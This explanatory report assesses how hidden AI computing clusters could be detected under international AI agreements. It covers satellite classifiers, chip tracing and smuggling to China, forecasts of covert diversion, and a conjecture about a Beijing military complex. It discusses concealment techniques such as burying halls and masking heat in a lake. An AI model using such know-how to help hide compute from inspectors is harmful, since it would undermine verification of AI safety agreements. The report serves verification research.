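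Disguise and off-grid power make clusters harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. They rate satellites as partly effective at detecting a concealed cluster of 100,000 and ineffective at detecting one of 10,000. The ratings are their judgements rather than test results, and they say the effect of concealment is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also have detection methods that public research does not cover.

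### What Clymer's classifier tested

The 10-megawatt figure depends heavily on one image classifier, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier is a program that decides whether an image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

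The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the classifier might have recognised a site of 5 megawatts. It recognised all 30 sites above 10 megawatts, but it could still miss nearly 10 percent of such sites in general.

A high detection rate also doesn't rule out many false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged even one ordinary building in 1,000, a nationwide search would flag far more ordinary buildings than secret data centres, as in the hypothetical example of North Korea's tunnels.

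The test is almost irrelevant to buried sites. The classifier can only use what appears in the image, and a hall like the one at Lefdal has no cooling units outside. An image of such a site might show a portal, a road and a power line, which the classifier is unlikely to have learned to associate with computers. Its four misses were small, ordinary-looking buildings, so they don't show how it would perform on a 100-megawatt hall inside a mountain. Somebody could train a new classifier on underground data centres, but very few are known, and a great many portals lead to something else.

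### Counting chips instead of buildings

Every AI chip has a manufacturer and a first buyer, so investigators can count chips without finding the buildings that hold them. Counting chips is therefore just as useful for buried clusters as for those on the surface. The supply chain also depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

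Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

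The bound may be much too high, because a million untraced chips would probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. But it could also be too low, because it assumes that a secret cluster would contain only chips whose owners are unknown. A government could requisition chips from a company whose purchases are well documented.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. Some 17 million were outside its public catalogue, though it had looked only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts may go unreported and could together hold significant computing power.

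Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may not know who is using a data centre even when it has analysed the building perfectly. AI companies rent computers from cloud providers, sometimes under secret arrangements. A government could therefore run a secret AI project in a well-known data centre.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips can escape tracking. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

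The researchers estimated the total in two ways, first by looking at diversion, meaning how chips leave legal supply chains, and then by looking at resale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
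| Resale | Number of sellers and their reported volumes | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the resale figure even though the researchers gave more weight to diversion. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pushes the median up.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never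 have reached China.

The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips. It gives the plausible range for this share as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

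Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's, but they are not independent checks on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also took much of its resale method from CNAS, including the range for how many chips each seller handles.

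According to Epoch AI, the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. That is close to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to China in its worldwide count, so the smuggled chips may be among the 3.36 million attributed to other owners.

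This evidence shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear from official records, but not that anyone has hidden a large cluster. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and reporters found 70 to 100 sellers there openly looking for customers. One vendor described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. The buyers were evading American export rules and had no particular reason to hide their buildings. If a government collected all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, the site would need several hundred megawatts and would have the heat problem described in the previous section.

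### How much a prepared government could divert

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much a government could hide if it planned ahead. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Their agreement, Plan A, would require both countries to declare their chips and move them to data centres that the other could inspect, so the group had to consider what would happen if one country cheated.

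A competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range), according to the Plan A group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent and suggests that an American project could probably hide a similar amount, though the group has studied that less closely.

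According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay that a contributor to the scenario wrote in a personal capacity, the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. That leaves 1.5 percent hidden, which is slightly above the top of the supplement's range and three times its median.

In absolute terms, the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is far more than the 10,000 to 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, but the two estimates are for different times. If 1.5 million is 0.5 percent of the total, the group expects the world to have about 300 million H100-equivalents when the deal starts, nearly 15 times Epoch AI's count. Half a percent of Epoch's count would be about 100,000, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

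The AI Futures Project also set a fairly loose standard for secrecy, counting computing power that China could divert "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". American analysts might suspect a secret cluster, or even know about the building, and still lack proof of what was inside. They were in this position for years with Yamantau and Fordow.

The estimate covers only the diversion of chips, not the chance that someone discovers the project later, while it is running. Chips stored in crates give off no heat, but 1.5 million H100-equivalents in use would need 300 megawatts even at 0.2 kilowatts each. Dividing them among several sites would make each site harder to notice but would give more people a chance to reveal the project.

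These figures come from forecasters' judgement and modelling. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. The co-author estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project would overtake the deal, or be on course to do so, in the first ten years. They see a larger danger in the deal breaking down or seriously degrading, which they give a 50 percent chance over the same period.

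Hidden clusters would also become harder to rule out as the world built more chips. With 20.2 million H100-equivalents in existence, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 percent of them to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000. With 300 million, they would have to account for 99.97 percent.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Whether a cluster of 10,000 chips matters depends on the rule it would break. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposed agreements, including limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵. Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷, as do Miotti and colleagues.

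An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, which is a realistic assumption, the time needed to reach each limit is easy to calculate.

| Prohibited above | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 8 years | about 9 months |

A cluster at the limit of what satellites can detect could therefore break the strictest rule in a few days. It would be a poor way to break the loosest rule, because the builder would have to keep the cluster secret for eight years, by which time its chips would be badly out of date.

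Some proposals also set thresholds for cluster size. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 1/600 the size of the undisguised sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would prohibit those above 10²⁰, or roughly 100,000. Satellites might help enforce these last two limits against builders who don't try to hide, but they wouldn't help find a cluster of 16 chips, which fits in two servers.

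A small project would also progress more slowly. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to speed up AI research, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that this acceleration would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. The estimate ranges from 3.5 to 8 times, mostly because the current pace of AI software improvement is uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

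### Three proposals for finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten classified the measures in eight proposals for verifying an agreement on AI. The table covers three that concentrate on verification, all from 2025: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues. A "no" means that Koopmanschap and Barten found no such measure in the proposal, not that the proposal rejected the idea.

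| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Images from aircraft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data on electricity use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vibration and other geophysical sensing | Yes | No | No |
| Intercepts and cyber intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human sources and interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
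| Tracking where AI researchers work | Yes | No | No |
| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three proposals combine satellite images with informants and inspections, as governments and the IAEA did at Fordow. They differ mainly in their supporting methods. Scher and Thiergart propose the widest range and are the only ones to include geophysical sensing, which would be of little use until someone could place instruments near a suspected site. Tracking researchers could provide a lead if a group of specialists suddenly changed jobs and stopped publishing, but they might instead have joined a company that keeps its work confidential.

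Monitoring by electricity data or aircraft depends on the government under inspection, which controls its utilities and airspace, but monitoring by satellite does not. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. The recommendation suggests IFP considers the present means inadequate, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

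A challenge inspection lets one side visit a place that the other has not declared. It could answer the question that images leave open, but inspectors need a reason to choose the site and must arrive quickly. At Kumchang-ri, nine months passed between the newspaper story and the visit. A crew could remove every computer from a hall in that time, but would have much more trouble removing the transformers, large pipes and cooling plant without leaving traces. A late inspection might therefore still establish what the hall had been for.

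Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of verification most likely to fail as the permitted size falls. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared data centres. If the tracking worked, no new chips could reach hidden clusters after an agreement began, so inspectors would need to search for them only at the start. The hidden clusters would also fall further behind as declared sites installed better chips. A government that expected an agreement would have a strong reason to hide chips beforehand, which is why the AI Futures Project's estimate assumes a year's head start.

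### The Beijing conjecture

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster argues that a new military complex in south-west Beijing could contain a secret data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but was giving his personal opinion.

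The complex covers about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres), ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction, according to Financial Times reporting that Webster cites. He accepts that it probably serves as a hardened command centre, but argues that this purpose would also explain heavy security and digging, so a data centre could share the site without attracting extra attention. There is room to expand, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also argues that training a very advanced model works best on one enormous campus, because computers in separate places lose time exchanging data.

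Webster says his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that a Chinese government committed to such a project would try to conceal the evidence. That would be equally true of any guarded site in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one.

The other arguments show that the site would be suitable, but not that anyone has used it this way. The size comparison is also doubtful. Webster compares the 1,500 acres with 92 acres for a campus Meta is planning in Louisiana, but 92 acres is almost exactly 4 million square feet, which looks like the floor area of the buildings rather than the area of the campus. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect training methods that require less communication to make scattered clusters more practical, so a single campus may become less necessary over time.

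An analyst could test the conjecture by checking whether the lake is unusually warm. If the lake were as large as the whole complex, a data centre releasing 1,000 megawatts of heat into it would keep the surface about 4 °C warmer than normal. The analyst could look for this warming in free thermal images by comparing the lake with others nearby, before and after construction. A normal temperature would be strong evidence that no working data centre of that size was using the lake for cooling. It would not rule out a much smaller cluster, or a large one that had not yet started running.
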